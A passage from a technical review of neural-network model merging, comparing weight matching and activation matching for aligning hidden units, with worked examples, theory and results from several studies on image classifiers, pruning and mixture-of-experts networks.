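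The result is reversed on inputs that almost never occur. On (0, 1), where the second input is ten standard deviations from its mean, networks A and B and the swapped average all output 2, while the unswapped average outputs 0. Activation matching thus finds the unswapped pairing, which suits the usual data, whereas weight matching finds the swapped pairing, which suits a direction in which the data barely vary.

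The two methods can agree even when the weights are far apart. Ito and colleagues give an example with two layers of three units each. The distance between the weights is 1.236, about three quarters of the length of either set of weights, but the outputs are the same on every input along one particular direction. On these inputs, pairing the units in their given order makes the activation distance zero. The given order is also the best pairing by weights, since the next best has a distance of about 1.8. The methods disagree only if some other pairing has closer weights, as in the two-unit example.

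### Weights that the inputs never test

If the variance of the second input falls to zero, A1 and B1 respond identically to every input that occurs, and so do A2 and B2. But the weight costs remain 32 and 4.5, so weight matching still swaps the units. The theory of Bürgin and colleagues covers this case, in which the weights differ in directions along which the inputs never vary.

They define a unit's effective function class as the set of functions that the unit can compute on the inputs its layer actually receives. Suppose that each input is a list of $d$ numbers but that all inputs lie in a subspace with only $k$ dimensions. Let the columns of $U$ be $k$ perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span this subspace. In an ordinary layer without biases, two units with incoming weights $w$ and $w'$ compute the same function on these inputs if

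$$U^\top(w-w')=0,$$

that is, if the difference between their weights is perpendicular to every input. The $k$ numbers in $U^\top w$ determine what the unit does, and the weights are free to differ in the other $d-k$ directions. In these directions the second-moment matrix $C$ is zero, so activation matching ignores them, while weight matching counts them in full.

Different values of $U^\top w$ give different functions only under a further assumption. A ReLU outputs zero for every negative sum, whatever its size, so Bürgin and colleagues require enough pairs of opposite inputs, $x$ and $-x$, to span the subspace. Inputs taken directly from an earlier ReLU layer are never negative, so they cannot meet this condition. Bürgin and colleagues expect their results to hold under weaker assumptions but do not prove this.

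Real inputs usually vary at least slightly in every direction. Let $\tau_k$ be the part of the inputs' mean square that lies outside the $k$ strongest directions. If two ReLU units agree whenever the inputs are projected onto those directions, the mean squared difference between their responses to the full inputs is at most

$$2\big(\|w\|^2+\|w'\|^2\big)\,\tau_k.$$

In the two-unit example with variances 1 and 0.01, keeping only the first direction leaves $\tau_1=0.01$. The limit for A1 and B1 is 2×(5 + 5)×0.01 = 0.20, and their pre-activations differ by 0.16. Two units can therefore have nearly the same pre-activations on the data even if their weights are far apart.

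Such differences do not always change a pairing. Weights on inputs that are always zero, like the blank corner pixels, keep their random starting values unless training uses weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step. Suppose each unit has $q$ such weights with standard deviation $s$. They add a random number with mean 0 and standard deviation $s^2\sqrt{q}$ to every score in the weight-matching table. With 100 weights and $s=0.05$, this standard deviation is 0.025, which can change the result only if two pairings have almost equal totals. Weight decay shrinks these weights slowly. Halving them takes about 69,000 steps at the learning rate of 0.001 and decay of 0.01 that Bürgin and colleagues used for handwritten digits.

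The main question of their paper is when a unit in a given position will learn the same feature in every run, so that no matching is needed. They call this neuron identifiability. Ordinary layers do not have it, because any unit can take any role. Some researchers try to create it by fixing part of the architecture, so that the layer's weights are

$$W_{\text{eff}}=F+D\odot W,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matrices entry by entry. Only $W$ changes during training. $F$ contains fixed weights and $D$ fixed multipliers, with a zero wherever training cannot change a weight, and both are the same in every run. If each unit has a different pattern of fixed weights, reordering the units no longer leaves the network's function unchanged in general. One might expect every feature to acquire a permanent place.

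Bürgin and colleagues show that this is not enough. They define the realisation cost of a function for a given unit as the length of the shortest trainable weight vector with which the unit can compute it. Training tends to favour short weight vectors, especially with weight decay, so a feature will tend to settle in a unit where its realisation cost is low. In one of their examples, the inputs have four coordinates, of which the second is always $\varepsilon$ times the first and the fourth is always $\varepsilon$ times the third. Unit 1 can read only coordinates 1 and 4, and unit 2 only coordinates 2 and 3. If $\varepsilon=0.1$, unit 1 can still obtain the value of coordinate 3 from coordinate 4, but it needs a weight ten times as large as unit 2 does. If $\varepsilon=1$, both units can obtain the value of every coordinate with weights of the same size, so neither unit is favoured for any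 feature.

The main result concerns the cost of exchanging two units' functions. It is simplest if all of $W$ is trainable, with multipliers of 1. Write $v_i=U^\top f_i$ for the part of unit $i$'s fixed weights $f_i$ that the inputs can reach, and $a_i$ for the $k$ numbers that describe its learned function. Exchanging the functions of units $i$ and $j$ changes the total squared cost by

$$2\,(a_i-a_j)^\top(v_i-v_j).$$

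In an ordinary layer, every $v_i$ is zero and the exchange has no penalty. If the fixed weights are much larger than the trained ones, $a_i$ is close to $v_i$, and the penalty is about $2\|v_i-v_j\|^2$. Bürgin and colleagues prove a version of this for general $D$ and any permutation. Fixed weights can therefore be used to tell units apart only if those weights differ in directions that the inputs span.

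The smallest gap between any two $v_i$ depends strongly on $k$, the number of those directions. With $m$ units and random fixed weights, the theory gives a lower bound on this gap proportional to $\sqrt{k}\,m^{-2/k}$. For 64 units, the factor $m^{-2/k}$ is 0.016 if the inputs have two dimensions, 0.35 if they have eight, and 0.77 if they have 32. In a low-dimensional space, some units must be close together, and these can exchange roles with only small changes to their $v_i$.

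Bürgin and colleagues tested this prediction on artificial data with five classes and 128 input coordinates, where the data filled only 2, 8 or 32 dimensions. They trained pairs of networks with 64 units per hidden layer and large fixed weights, then averaged each pair without matching units. Averaging lowered training accuracy by 46.4 percentage points for two dimensions, 15.7 for eight and 6.1 for 32. The trend matches the prediction, but each figure averages only two pairs of networks.

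Fixing weights at zero had little effect in networks trained on real images. For handwritten digits, Bürgin and colleagues fixed 64 of each unit's incoming weights in the first three layers of a four-layer network. When they used large random values, two networks could be averaged without matching their units. The barrier remained high when they used zeros instead, and activation matching lowered it about as well as in a standard network. This is probably because a unit with no connection to one pixel can get nearly the same information from correlated pixels.

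Another of their experiments varied this redundancy. The data consisted of two independent numbers, each copied into one to ten of the 20 input coordinates. Each incoming weight had a 15% chance of being trainable and was otherwise zero. A unit therefore had a 15% chance of being able to read a given number if there was one copy, and an 80% chance if there were ten. Averaging without matching worked when there was one copy and failed when there were many.

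In these experiments, Bürgin and colleagues aligned units by their activations, so the results do not compare the two matching methods. But they show that networks can differ in exact symmetry and still behave alike on the data, and in that case comparing weights can mislead.

### Telling a real disagreement from a failed search

When the two methods return different permutations for trained networks, the cause may be the data, as in the examples above, or the weight-matching algorithm may have failed to find the best pairing. Activation matching always finds the best pairing by its own measure, because the Hungarian algorithm solves each layer exactly. To find the cause, a researcher can compute both methods' objectives at both permutations.

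The tiny networks from the previous section are a test case. The table shows their results for the input $x=1$, summed over all layers. A higher product of weights means the weights are closer together.

| Procedure | Product of all weights | Squared distance between activations |
|---|---|---|
| Single pass, incoming weights only | 2.31 | 1.98 |
| Activation matching | 3.21 | 0.02 |
| Coordinate descent on all weights | 4.20 | 0.04 |

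The single pass reaches a product of 2.31, while activation matching reaches 3.21 without using the weights. The single pass has therefore failed when judged by all the weights, so its disagreement with activation matching is not evidence that the two measures of similarity conflict.

The permutations found by coordinate descent bring the weights closer together than those found by activation matching, but leave the activations farther apart. The two methods therefore disagree, even if coordinate descent has not found the best possible pairing. A perfect weight-matching algorithm would not return the activation-matching pairing either, because a pairing with closer weights exists.

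A comparison of the two pairings must use the quantities that the methods optimised. Weight mismatch must cover the whole network, and activation mismatch must use the same kind of response that activation matching used, either before or after the nonlinearity. Activation mismatch should also be measured on fresh inputs, in case the difference comes from the particular sample. If the two pairings have equal activation mismatch, the inputs give no basis for preferring either, and which one activation matching returns is arbitrary.

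If activation matching finds closer weights than coordinate descent did, coordinate descent missed a better permutation, but the two measures may still conflict. To check, the researcher can restart coordinate descent from the activation-matching permutation. Each step can only bring the weights closer, so if the algorithm leaves that permutation, the measures conflict. If it stays, the two methods may agree, though another permutation could bring the weights closer still.

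A result from Sharma and colleagues shows why the test is useful. They trained pairs of image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and matched them at the end of training. The same permutation also aligned the networks at earlier stages of training, with error barriers of 3% to 8%, compared with about 70% between finished networks without matching. But when they applied weight matching directly to the unfinished networks, it failed to align them until about epoch 80 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). It had similar difficulty aligning networks from which they had removed many of the smallest weights.

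Weight matching did not find a good permutation in these cases even though one existed, so Sharma and colleagues do not treat a failed search as evidence that no such permutation exists. The barriers alone do not show whether the algorithm failed to minimize the distance between the weights or whether that distance was the wrong measure to minimize. One could find out by applying the permutation from the finished networks to the unfinished ones and measuring the distance between their weights. If the distance is smaller than the one weight matching reached, the algorithm missed a better solution. If it is larger, the pairing with the closest weights is not the one that averages well, and a better algorithm for weight matching would not help.

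## Do the two methods differ on trained networks?

Matching two fully trained image classifiers by either method and then averaging their weights usually gives about equally accurate networks. The two methods can still return different permutations for these classifiers, so similar accuracy doesn't imply the same pairing. The methods differ more early in training and after heavy pruning, when weight matching often misses pairings that have been shown to work.

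### Agreement on finished networks

Singh and Jaggi published an early side-by-side comparison. They trained two small fully connected networks for ten epochs on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using different seeds. Each network classified about 97.7% of the test images correctly, but averaging them without matching gave only 73.8%. Matching first gave these accuracies:

| What the matching compares | Partial partners allowed | One partner each |
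|---|---|---|
| Incoming weights | 95.66% | 96.63% |
| Responses to 200 images | 95.78% | 96.21% |

Activation matching does better in one column and weight matching in the other. The gaps are 0.12 and 0.42 percentage points, while the activation matching results have standard deviations of 0.52 and 0.36 points. With only one pair of networks, these gaps are not evidence that either method is better.

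Activation matching did this well only with enough images. In the version with partial partners, two images gave an accuracy of 25%, far worse than no matching. Ten images gave 75%, 25 gave 91% and 100 gave 95.4%. Two images give only two numbers per unit, too few to tell the units of a layer apart. Tatro and colleagues, who used at least 2,500 images, found that the number of images made no difference.

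Singh and Jaggi's main results for larger networks use only one method per architecture, so they cannot be used to compare the two methods. Weight matching raised the accuracy of averaged VGG11 networks from 17% to 86%, and activation matching raised the accuracy of averaged ResNet18 networks from 18% to 67%.

Ainsworth and colleagues found similar agreement in 2022. On digit classifiers with three hidden layers of 512 units, both methods reduced the barrier to zero, though activation matching did slightly worse. Straight-through estimator matching, which searches directly for the permutation that gives the merged network the lowest loss, also reduced it to zero. Weight and activation matching also performed similarly on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On ImageNet, matching cut the barrier between two ResNet50 networks by 67%. The paper gives loss curves but no table of barriers by method, so small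 differences are hard to judge.

Ainsworth and colleagues describe weight matching as orders of magnitude faster, but the gap depends on how many inputs activation matching uses. Singh and Jaggi needed about 5 seconds to merge two VGG11 networks by activations, using a few hundred images, and 2.5 seconds by weights.

The two methods also fail in some of the same cases. Ainsworth and colleagues list several where their techniques did not work: narrow networks, networks in the first stages of training, VGG networks on MNIST, and digit classifiers trained with an unsuitable learning rate. They also list ConvNeXt, an image classifier in which many filters take input from only one channel each, which leaves few ways to reorder the channels.

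### Similar averages from distant weights

Ito and colleagues found that neither method brings the two networks' weights close together, so closeness does not explain the agreement between the methods. They trained digit and clothing classifiers with three hidden layers of 512 units, VGG11 networks four times the usual width, and ResNet20 networks sixteen times the usual width. They merged five pairs of each kind by both methods. The table gives the mean distance between the two networks' weights, and the merged network's test accuracy with its standard deviation.

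| Network and data | Distance before | After weight matching | After activation matching | Accuracy, weight matching | Accuracy, activation matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11, CIFAR-10 | 799.5 | 746.5 | 742.3 | 85.5 ± 3.3% | 88.8 ± 0.2% |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 710.8 | 661.1 | 671.4 | 88.8 ± 0.4% | 89.2 ± 0.2% |
| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST | 121.9 | 100.0 | 109.0 | 88.3 ± 0.4% | 88.4 ± 0.2% |
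| Fully connected, MNIST | 81.2 | 64.8 | 68.7 | 98.4 ± 0.1% | 98.3 ± 0.1% |

Weight matching shortened the distance by only 7% for the two convolutional networks and by 18% and 20% for the fully connected ones. If the unmatched weights are roughly perpendicular and of equal length, a 20% reduction means the matched weights have a cosine similarity of about 0.36, and a 7% reduction means about 0.13, compared with 1 for identical weights.

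Both methods left small barriers. Weight matching left 0.04 for VGG11 and 0.17 for ResNet20, and activation matching left 0.08 and 0.19. For the fully connected networks, both methods produced merged networks with a lower loss than the originals.

Ito and colleagues also tested whether the networks' closeness could explain the small barriers. If two networks are close, the slope and curvature of the loss at each one predict the loss between them. After weight matching, this method predicted a barrier of 3.0 for VGG11 and 7.5 for ResNet20, far above the real values, because the networks were too far apart for the approximation to hold. The prediction came near the real value only on MNIST.

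### The directions that matter most

Their own explanation uses the singular value decomposition, which writes a layer's weight matrix as a sum of simple components:

$$W=\sum_i s_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}.$$

Component $i$ measures how far the layer's input points along the direction $v_i$, multiplies the result by the strength $s_i$ (the singular value), and adds that much of the direction $u_i$ to the output. The $v_i$ have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, and the same is true of the $u_i$. Reordering units shuffles the entries of these vectors but cannot change the strengths. This is not an obstacle, because ten networks trained from different seeds had almost the same strengths in their hidden layers and differed in their directions.

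Ito and colleagues prove that minimising the distance between the weights is the same as maximising

$$\sum_{\ell,i,j}s_i^{A}s_j^{B}\,\big(u_i^{A}\cdot P_\ell u_j^{B}\big)\big(v_i^{A}\cdot P_{\ell-1}v_j^{B}\big),$$

where every strength and direction belongs to layer $\ell$. Each term measures how well a component of network A lines up with a component of the reordered network B, and the product of their strengths sets how much this counts. Lining up two components of strength 3 adds 9 to the total, while lining up two of strength 0.3 adds 0.09. Weight matching therefore favours the strong components.

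They checked this on trained networks by computing an alignment score, which is 1 if all the directions match and about 0 if they are unrelated. The score was close to 0 without matching. Weight matching raised it, and more so for strong components, those with at least 0.3 times the largest strength. Even for strong components, the score was only around 0.2 for VGG11 and ResNet20. However, the score between the merged network and the networks it came from exceeded 0.8 for the strong components of the fully connected networks.

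Partial alignment can be enough because of how the inputs are distributed. Suppose that a layer in A and the matched layer in B receive the same input $z$. Ito and colleagues' Theorem 4.2 bounds the mean difference between their outputs by

$$C\Big(\sum_i (s_i^{A})^2\,\mathbb{E}(v_i^{A}\cdot z)^2+\sum_i (s_i^{B})^2\,\mathbb{E}(v_i^{B}\cdot z)^2-2\sum_{i,j}s_i^{A}s_j^{B}\,(u_i^{A}\cdot u_j^{B})\,\mathbb{E}\big[(v_i^{A}\cdot z)(v_j^{B}\cdot z)\big]\Big)^{1/2}.$$

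The constant $C$ depends on the nonlinear function and is 1 for ReLU. The expression in the large brackets is the second-moment formula from the previous section, applied to a whole layer and written out by component. Every term contains the product of an input with some direction $v$, so a component matters only to the extent that inputs point along its direction.

A made-up example shows how large this effect can be. Two networks, A and B, each have a layer with one component of strength 3 and 500 components of strength 0.3. Each component in A reads the same input direction as its counterpart in B. The inputs have a mean square of 1 along the strong component's direction and 0.01 along each weak component's direction. Before matching, the output directions of each pair of counterparts are perpendicular. Matching aligns the output directions of the strong pair but not those of any weak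 pair.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance between weights | 108 | 90 |
| Mean squared difference between pre-activations | 18.9 | 0.9 |

The distance between the weights (the square root of the first row) falls by only 9%, about as much as in the real convolutional networks. The squared difference between the responses falls by 95%.

This explains the real results only if inputs concentrate on the strong directions. Ito and colleagues measured the mean square of the inputs along each direction $v_i$ and found that they generally do in the hidden layers, but not in the input and output layers. They report this as an observation. One likely reason is that a step of plain SGD changes a unit's incoming weights only along the inputs that the layer has just received, so the weights grow mainly in directions where inputs are large. The networks in these experiments were trained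 with Adam, which rescales each weight's change separately, so the argument holds only roughly for them.

The same account explains why wide networks are easier to merge. When Ito and colleagues widened VGG11 and ResNet20, strong components made up a smaller share of the total, and inputs concentrated on them more. Weight matching aligned the strong components better in wider networks, though its alignment over all components got worse. Higher learning rates and stronger weight decay also reduced the share of strong components, and other researchers had already noticed that both make merging easier.

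### Does activation matching work on the same principle?

Ito and colleagues conclude that activation matching succeeds for much the same reason as weight matching. Its alignment scores closely resembled those of weight matching, with strong components again better aligned than weak ones, and the barriers were similar. This is good evidence for their conclusion, but much weaker evidence that the two methods pair the same units.

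Suppose a layer has four units and one strong component, whose output direction is (0.7, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1) in both networks. Units 1 and 2 contribute equally to it, so swapping them in network B leaves the alignment at its maximum of 1, whereas swapping units 1 and 3 reduces it to 0.64. How units 1 and 2 are matched therefore depends on the weaker components, which the two methods treat differently. In the made-up layer with 501 components, aligning the strong component counts 100 times as much as aligning a weak one in weight matching and 10,000 times as much in activation matching.

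The two methods returned different permutations for at least one pair of networks of each kind. Both started from the same pairs, so identical permutations would have left identical distances, but the mean distances differ in all four rows of the table.

For ResNet20 and the fully connected networks, weight matching aligned the weights more closely than activation matching did. Activation matching finds the pairing of units with the closest activations, so its pairing also had closer activations than weight matching's, unless the two tied. The two measures of similarity therefore conflicted on at least one pair of networks of each kind, although the merged networks were almost equally accurate.

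On VGG11, however, activation matching left a smaller mean distance between the weights than weight matching did, even though weight matching is designed to minimise that distance. The weight-matching search must therefore have missed a better solution on at least one pair. This may also be why the accuracy of its merged networks varied so much, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points against 0.2 for activation matching. Ito and colleagues used gradient descent to adjust all layers at once, and the usual coordinate descent might have done better or worse.

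### Networks early in training

Sharma and colleagues compared the methods under a wider range of conditions and concluded that activation matching is generally more robust, though not always better. They too found the methods equally good for wide networks at the end of training, but saw differences when they used networks from earlier in training. Their main experiments used VGG-16 at its standard width on CIFAR-10, with results averaged over five repetitions.

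Weight matching fails on the unfinished networks until about epoch 80, although the permutation from the end of training aligns them. Sharma and colleagues found that, early in training, weight matching brings the weights closer together than the permutation from the end of training does, yet gives a much worse average. A better search would therefore not solve the problem, because at this stage close weights are a poor sign that two units correspond.

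Activation matching could use earlier checkpoints than weight matching to find a permutation that worked throughout training. Singh and Jaggi's results on MNIST digit classifiers are consistent with this. After one epoch, their two networks each had about 92% accuracy. Averaging them gave 47% accuracy without matching and 87% after activation matching on 50 images. They did not repeat this test with weight matching, and MNIST is a much easier task than CIFAR-10.

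Sharma and colleagues suggest that the weights belonging to some important features are still too small and too alike at this stage. A rough calculation shows why this would hurt weight matching more. A convolutional unit that reads 64 channels through 3×3 filters has 576 incoming weights, and a common initialisation gives these weights a variance of 2/576. For two units from different seeds, the products of their random starting weights add noise with a standard deviation of 0.083 to the weight-matching score. If the inputs vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, only the noise along those ten directions affects the activations, and its standard deviation is 0.011. A learned similarity that adds 0.05 to the score would usually be lost in the noise under weight matching but visible under activation matching. Weight matching would also tend to pair units whose starting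 weights happen to be alike, which would explain how it finds closer weights but a worse average of the two networks.

From about epoch 10, however, the permutation found by weight matching gives almost as low a barrier between the *finished* networks as the one found at the end of training. When the same permutation is applied to the networks as they continue training, the barrier first rises and then falls. This temporary rise seems to depend on the architecture, and ResNet-20 showed a different pattern. The failure of weight matching before epoch 80 therefore concerns only merging the unfinished networks in this experiment, whose weights already contain some information about which units will correspond.

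### Lower layers first

Some of that information appears in the layers nearest the input. To find out when each layer becomes matchable, Sharma and colleagues computed permutations using the first $k$ layers from an earlier epoch and the remaining layers from the end of training. They then applied these permutations to the finished networks. When $k$ was small, an early epoch was enough to give a barrier as low as the final permutation gives. As $k$ increased, they needed a later epoch to match that barrier.

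They also counted how many units a permutation from early in training pairs the same way as the final one. The share was highest in the lower layers and generally grew during training. This fits earlier findings that layers near the input stabilize first. It also suits weight matching, which can compare units' incoming weights only once the previous layer's units have been matched.

The layers become matchable at least partly together. When Sharma and colleagues took every layer except one from an earlier epoch, the barrier depended mostly on the epoch and hardly at all on which layer was the exception. They infer that the useful information is spread over many layers.

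### Large weights and pruned networks

A product of two small weights adds little to a weight-matching score, so large weights should decide the result. Sharma and colleagues tested this by setting weights to zero before matching. Removing the smallest weights generally did not raise the barrier, while removing the same number at random did. This held at several stages of training, and later checkpoints could lose a larger share of their small weights before the matching got worse. Large weights seem to indicate a unit's role better as training goes on.

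A matrix can have a strong component without having any large weights. A 512 × 512 matrix in which every weight is 0.01 has a single component of strength 5.12, while a matrix with one weight of 1 and zeros elsewhere has a single component of strength 1. Removing small weights would destroy the stronger component. The pruning result therefore agrees with the analysis by Ito and colleagues only if the strong components of trained networks consist largely of large weights, which neither experiment establishes.

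Pruning interferes more with matching when it is part of training. In iterative magnitude pruning, researchers train a network, delete the 20% of weights smallest in magnitude, reset the others to their values from early in training, and train again. After $i$ rounds, a fraction $0.8^i$ of the weights remains. Sharma and colleagues did this separately for two networks from different seeds and tried to match the resulting sparse networks.

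Weight matching between the sparse networks left high barriers. Matching the original dense networks, by weights or by activations, gave a permutation that also better aligned the sparse networks pruned from them. The finding that small weights are dispensable came from a different procedure, deleting them once, which leaves the large weights unchanged. Repeated pruning retrains the remaining weights after every round, and each network keeps a different set of connections, so many weights in one network are matched with zeros in the other.

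Weight matching did better in one test that transferred a pruning pattern between networks. Sharma and colleagues took the pattern of deleted weights from network A, applied it to the reordered network B, returned B's weights to their values from early in training and retrained it. After reordering by weight matching, B reached the accuracy of the dense network with as little as 7% of its weights left. Permutations from activation matching worked only with less extreme pruning. A plausible reason is that a pruning pattern specifies individual connections, which weight matching compares directly, while activation matching compares only what each unit computes from all its connections together.

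Training settings also matter. With a peak learning rate of 0.001 and weak weight decay, both methods failed on VGG-16. With a learning rate of 0.1 and no weight decay, Sharma and colleagues report that activation matching found a permutation that worked throughout training. Ito and colleagues' analysis would predict the failure at the low learning rate, since low rates leave more strong components to align.

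### Weighing the two accounts

The conclusions that the two methods follow "the same principle" and that "activation matching is more robust" rest on different networks. Ito and colleagues studied fully trained networks, and their convolutional ones were very wide. Sharma and colleagues also found no advantage for activation matching under these conditions. The evidence for greater robustness comes mainly from partly trained networks, pruned networks and less favourable training settings.

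The singular-value account gives a reason to expect the early failures. It requires that a few components be much stronger than the rest and that the inputs point along them. Neither holds for random starting weights. In a large square matrix of independent random numbers, about 62% of the singular values exceed 0.3 times the largest, so there is no small group of strong components to align, and the random directions are unrelated to the data. Training has to create both conditions, and Ito and colleagues measured them in finished networks. Repeating the measurements at epochs 10, 40 and 80 of a run like those of Sharma and colleagues would show whether weight matching begins to work when the conditions appear.

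If the aim is a good average of two wide, fully trained image classifiers, the evidence gives little reason to prefer either method. For partly trained networks, activation matching is the safer choice if suitable data is available. For pruned networks, it is better to match the dense originals if they still exist. These recommendations concern merging, and there is less evidence to guide a researcher who wants to know which units correspond.

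### Other architectures and other data

All the direct comparisons above use image classifiers. In *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures*, Tran, Bui and colleagues (2025) extended weight matching to networks that contain several subnetworks, called experts, and a gate that sets how much each expert contributes to the output. The dense version uses every expert for every input, while the sparse version uses only the $k$ experts with the highest gating scores. After matching, they found low-loss straight paths between separately trained networks of both kinds.

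Matching now has two levels, since both the experts and the units inside each expert can change places. The gate has another symmetry, since adding the same number to every expert's gating score does not change the output. Only differences between the scores matter. With two experts, scores of 2 and 1 give weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and so do scores of 7 and 6. Such a shift makes the gates of two networks look farther apart, but it does not change how weight matching pairs the experts, because it changes the total squared distance by the same amount for every one-to-one pairing.

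Sparse gating makes experts harder to match because, as Tran and colleagues point out, an expert can behave in any way on inputs the gate does not send it. Two networks can therefore compute the same function with experts that agree only on the inputs they receive. Comparing the experts' weights also counts differences that never affect the output. So does comparing activations, if the researcher feeds every input to every expert. Comparing activations only on the inputs the gate sends to each expert avoids this, but two experts from different networks may have few such inputs in common.

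Transformers, the networks behind most language models, raise a further difficulty. The function of an attention head, the part that controls which words in a text the network relates to each other, depends on two weight matrices only through their product. Multiplying one matrix by any invertible matrix and the other by its inverse therefore leaves the function unchanged. This can mix the units instead of only reordering them, so a head may have no fixed set of units to pair. The feedforward layers between the attention layers do have ordinary hidden units, so both methods can in principle apply there.

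When two networks were trained on different data, activation matching requires choosing which inputs to use. Ainsworth and colleagues trained two ResNet20 networks on separate parts of CIFAR-100. The first part had 20% of its images from the first 50 classes and 80% from the other 50, and the second part had the reverse. They assumed that privacy rules forbade sharing the images, so they used only weight matching. The merged network had a lower test loss on the combined data than either original, but not a higher accuracy. For activation matching, they would have had to choose one network's images, the other's or a mixture, and each choice gives more weight to different classes.

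### How many units do both methods pair alike?

This is easy to compute. If $P_W$ and $P_Z$ are the permutations that weight and activation matching return for a layer of $n$ units, the share of units they pair identically is

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{trace}\big(P_W^{\top}P_Z\big).$$

Suppose weight matching pairs units A1 to A4 with B2, B1, B3 and B4, and activation matching pairs them with B2, B1, B4 and B3. The two methods agree on A1 and A2, which is 50% of the units. Two random permutations agree on one unit on average, whatever the size of the layer, so the chance level for 512 units is 0.2%.

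Sharma and colleagues used this measure to compare permutations from different epochs. They also used it to compare direct matching with matching through a third network, and found that the two gave quite different pairings. They did not use it to compare weight matching with activation matching, and no one seems to have published a count for those two methods on the same pair of trained networks.

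Ito and colleagues report that on MNIST, activation matching reduced the distance between the networks' weights by 12.5, compared with 16.5 for weight matching, so it achieved about three quarters of the reduction without using the weights. These distances don't show how many units the two methods match differently, because the remaining quarter could come from a few units with very different partners or from hundreds with slightly worse ones. A count alone wouldn't show how much the differences matter, since a swap between two near-duplicate units would count the same as a swap between two unrelated ones. To tell these cases apart, a researcher would need to record, for every unit on which the methods disagree, how much worse each method scores the other's choice.

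## Can a successful merge show which pairing is right?

When two methods return different pairings, one possible test is to average the networks using each pairing and count a pairing as correct if the averaged network still works. Averaging blends each unit of network A with its partner in network B. If the partners do the same job, the blended unit should still do it, but if they do different jobs, it does neither properly, and the damage grows from layer to layer.

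The argument assumes that a merge fails when the pairing is wrong. In the two-unit example with linear units, both possible pairings gave a perfect merge, but that example was built by hand. Whether the assumption holds for trained networks has to be tested by experiment.

### Searching for a good merge directly

Straight-through estimator matching tests the assumption, because it looks for a good merge and ignores whether paired units are alike. It chooses the permutation $\pi$ of network B that minimises

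$$L\big((\theta_A+\pi(\theta_B))/2\big),$$

the loss of the averaged network. Gradient descent cannot adjust a permutation, whose entries are all 0 or 1. Ito and colleagues therefore let the entries take fractional values, with every row and column summing to 1, and adjusted them on batches of training images.

They compared the result with weight matching using their alignment score,

$$R=\frac{\sum_{\ell,i,j}\big(u_i^{A}\cdot P_\ell u_j^{B}\big)\big(v_i^{A}\cdot P_{\ell-1}v_j^{B}\big)}{\sum_\ell n_\ell},$$

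where $u$ and $v$ are the output and input directions of a layer's components, and $n_\ell$ is the number of components counted in layer $\ell$. This is the sum that weight matching maximises, with every strength set to 1. Two components whose output directions have a cosine of 0.5 and whose input directions have a cosine of 0.4 add 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to the numerator. Two components that line up on only one side add nothing. The scores below count only strong components.

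| Network and data | Barrier, weight matching | Barrier, straight-through | Change in weight distance, weight matching | Change in weight distance, straight-through | Alignment score, straight-through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11, CIFAR-10 | 0.04 | 0.06 | −6.6% | +0.03% | 0.036 |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.167 | 0.119 | −7.0% | +0.05% | 0.013 |
| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST | −0.18 | −0.34 | −17.9% | −2.9% | 0.081 |
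| Fully connected, MNIST | −0.033 | −0.037 | −20.3% | −8.9% | 0.211 |

Weight matching had reached scores of around 0.2 for VGG11 and ResNet20. Straight-through matching produced similar barriers for both networks with almost no alignment, and it left the weights as far apart as before. The ResNet20 result is uncertain because its standard deviation is also 0.119, and the barriers averaged about 0.46 in a later experiment by the same group. The VGG11 result is more reliable, with barriers of 0.06 in this experiment and 0.08 and 0.10 in the later one.

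The score describes weights, so paired units could still respond alike even when it is low. But this is unlikely, because activation matching on the same networks raised the score about as much as weight matching did. Therefore, at least two different permutations merge the VGG11 networks well, and they can't both match each unit with its true counterpart unless the units they pair differently are near-duplicates.

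A successful merge is stronger evidence for a pairing if the merged loss was not used to find it. A layer of 512 units has so many possible orderings that a search for low merged loss may find one that works for reasons peculiar to the two networks. Weight matching and activation matching do not use the merged loss, so their pairings were not optimised for the result that the merge tests.

### Merging without any pairing

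A more basic problem is that very wide networks can be merged well without reordering any units. In *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025) averaged independently trained networks as they were. As they widened the networks, the accuracy of the average rose until it was close to that of the originals. The table gives the accuracy lost by merging, in percentage points, at the largest widths.

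| Network and data | Width multiplier | No matching | Weight matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 16 | 0.5 ± 0.2 | 0.0 ± 0.1 |
| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST | 16 | 2.5 ± 0.7 | 4.9 ± 4.4 |
| VGG11, CIFAR-10 | 16 | 1.3 ± 1.6 | 7.0 ± 3.7 |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 32 | 2.7 ± 1.5 | 5.1 ± 2.9 |

The spreads are too wide to conclude that matching does harm. But random permutations also gave accurate merged networks, so almost any pairing produces a successful merge at these widths.

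For example, suppose that two networks each have one input $x$, a hidden layer of many ReLU units and one output, and that both output $x$ when $x$ is positive. Network A uses only unit 1, with incoming and outgoing weights of 1, and network B uses only unit 2, with the same weights. The correct pairing matches A's unit 1 with B's unit 2. Without it, each of these units is averaged with an unused unit, whose weights are 0, so units 1 and 2 of the merged network both have incoming and outgoing weights of 0.5. The merged network keeps both networks' units and outputs 0.25$x$ + 0.25$x$ = 0.5$x$, which is correct except for scale.

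The same thing can happen in a deep network. Let $z_A$ and $z_B$ be the activations of one layer in the two networks, and suppose that the merged network's activations there are $c(z_A+z_B)$ for some number $c$. The averaged weights of the next layer turn these into

$$\frac{c}{2}\big(W_Az_A+W_Bz_B+W_Az_B+W_Bz_A\big).$$

The first two terms are what each network would compute alone. The last two vanish if each network's weights map the other's activations to zero, a condition that Ito and colleagues call reciprocal orthogonality. If the ReLU of the remaining sum also equals the sum of the two ReLUs, the next layer's activations are $c/2$ times the sum of the originals. Each layer therefore halves the scale, and the final output is proportional to the average of the two networks' outputs. With four layers of weights, it is an eighth of that average.

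Both conditions held better as width increased. In wide networks, most units barely varied, and the few active units of one network rarely coincided with those of the other. If 50 units are active in each network, a random pairing matches about 5 active units of one with active units of the other in a layer of 512, but only 0.3 in a layer of 8,192. High dimension also helps, because for two long lists of independent normal random numbers, the ReLU of the sum and the sum of the ReLUs have a cosine similarity of about 0.93. The trained wide networks exceeded this value, which suggests the separation of active units also matters.

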